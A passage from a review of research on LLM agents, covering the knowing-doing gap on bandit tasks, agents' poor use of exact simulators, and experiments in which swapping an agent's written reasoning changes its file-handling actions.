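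On WebShop, an agent trained with either new method on an eighth of the demonstrations did better than one that imitated all of them. The researchers also added later reinforcement learning in three environments, and in all three, agents that had first trained on their own alternative actions still did better than those that had only imitated demonstrations.

However, the explanations always assume that the expert was right. If the expert made a mistake, the model would learn to justify it. If an alternative would have worked equally well, the model still has to explain why it was worse. This may be why the second method worked best with two to four alternatives per step, whereas learning to predict results kept improving with more.

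Fu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Planning for Generalizable Agents’ Actions*, add causal reasoning to planning. One part of their system infers which features of the situation influence both the agent's actions and their results. Another part, the "What-If-Not" reward, evaluates a planned action based on what would happen if it were different, and the agent refines its plan accordingly. They report that agents adapted better to new situations and to unpredictable feedback in an open-world environment.

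### Knowing the right action and taking another

All these methods assume that an agent with a better prediction will act on it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using a bandit problem in which the options are buttons. They told Google's Gemma 2 27B to use UCB, a standard method that adds a bonus to each button's average payoff. The bonus is larger for buttons the agent has pressed less often, so the agent keeps exploring.

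The model identified the button with the highest UCB value 87 per cent of the time, but it then pressed that button in only 21 per cent of those cases. The researchers call this the "knowing-doing gap". In another 58 per cent of those cases (64 per cent according to the paper's introduction), the model pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, so the button it had identified must have been one it had never pressed.

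When the researchers made the agent try every button once at the start, the same model did almost as well as UCB. It could act on payoffs it had seen, but not on a calculation showing that it should explore more. The delivery robot that never enters the side corridor has the same problem, and a correct prediction about the corridor may not be enough to make it go in.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on two smaller Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. The models wrote out their reasoning before each choice, and training made them more likely to repeat reasoning and actions that led to higher rewards. Both lost less reward to bad choices, and the share of buttons the smaller one tried rose by 12 percentage points. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, its average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. The researchers conclude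 that training narrows the gap, but their main evidence is that the small models explored better and earned higher rewards. Repeating the test they gave the large model would have been more direct.

*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated a version of the test, with three buttons, on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to read scientific papers. When its reasoning was correct, the model chose the right button 50.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.6 per cent for the model it was trained from. Choosing at random would be right a third of the time, so both models still often failed to use their correct reasoning when choosing a button.

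Larger and newer models have this problem too. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) asked agents factual questions about the same situations in which they had to act. For every strong system tested, including a reasoning model, failing to act on known facts was the largest source of error. One system identified the state of the household game almost perfectly, but telling it the next sub-goal still raised its score by 16 points. No amount of extra facts had the same effect.

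*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a model can write out a correct algorithm and still fail to carry it out. It recommends having an ordinary program execute the algorithm instead, which avoids the problem when the right action can be calculated.

### Agents that had a perfect simulator

An agent can also fail to use predictions it is given. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the option of simulating an action before taking it. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, finding a place in a house, moving objects with a robot arm and playing Sokoban. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

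Average success nevertheless fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models. It stayed the same for one and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 simulated at least one action in only 21 per cent of cases. Llama 4 Maverick did so in almost every case, and its success fell the most, from 35 to 27 per cent.

Agents that simulated more often also succeeded less often, but hard tasks may have caused both the extra simulations and the failures. The researchers got better evidence by instructing agents to simulate every action before taking it. Average success fell in all four tasks, and by more than when simulation was optional. Many agents kept making new plans after each simulation without making progress. Others simulated only the action they already favoured, which could not reveal a better one.

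WebDreamer benefited from much less accurate predictions. A likely reason is that the program around its agent simulates every remaining option and carries out the one with the highest score, whereas Qian and colleagues' agents had to choose what to simulate, interpret the result and remember it. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies used different tasks and models. Qian and colleagues similarly recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them instead of checking a single guess.

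### Swapping an agent's reasoning

Agents often fail to act on what they know, so their written reasoning might have no influence on their actions. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested this in *Computation, Not Memory* by replacing the agent's written reasoning. Their agent has to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. It occasionally receives a message that a file's lock has changed, but has to work out from the history whether the file is now locked.

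The models broke the rule much less often when they reasoned before each command. The share of attempts to move or delete a file that broke the rule fell from 22.8 per cent to about 2 per cent for Qwen3-8B, and from 15.2 per cent to between 3 and 5 per cent for the newer Qwen3.5-9B.

The researchers then made pairs of histories that were identical except that a file was locked in one history and unlocked in the other. They let the agent reason about each history and then swapped the reasoning. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning, but it did in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning from the unlocked history. This was almost as often as it moved the file when it was unlocked (45 pairs). Changing the history while keeping the reasoning the same altered the decision in at most two pairs. Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way.

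When the file's lock had changed once since the start, Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, but the swap made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also found that agents in simple grid worlds followed reasoning transplanted from another decision when they had to choose immediately.

Two further tests suggest how these results fit with the knowing-doing gap, which they seem to contradict. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B an accurate table of every lock instead of letting it reason, 32 per cent of its attempts still broke the rule, compared with 6 per cent after its own reasoning about the same situations. When they edited only the statements about locks in a finished piece of reasoning, the agent's decision changed in only one pair. The agent apparently follows the conclusion about what to do much more than the facts that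 led to it. A correct prediction may therefore change nothing unless the reasoning also names the action that follows from it. This would also explain why a sub-goal helped the household agent more than extra facts did.

The same experiments show that keeping lessons as notes can cause errors when the notes go out of date. In 75 cases, the agent's notes correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, but the agent then received a new message that the file's lock had changed. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 cases when it could see its old notes and in 10 when it could not. With both the notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21 cases.

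CounterMem's records can also go out of date if someone reorganises the database, and Pu and colleagues leave detecting stale records to future work. Training an agent has the same problem, because its weights reflect the environment as it was during training. An engineer who finds a false record can delete it, but removing a false lesson from the weights usually takes more training.
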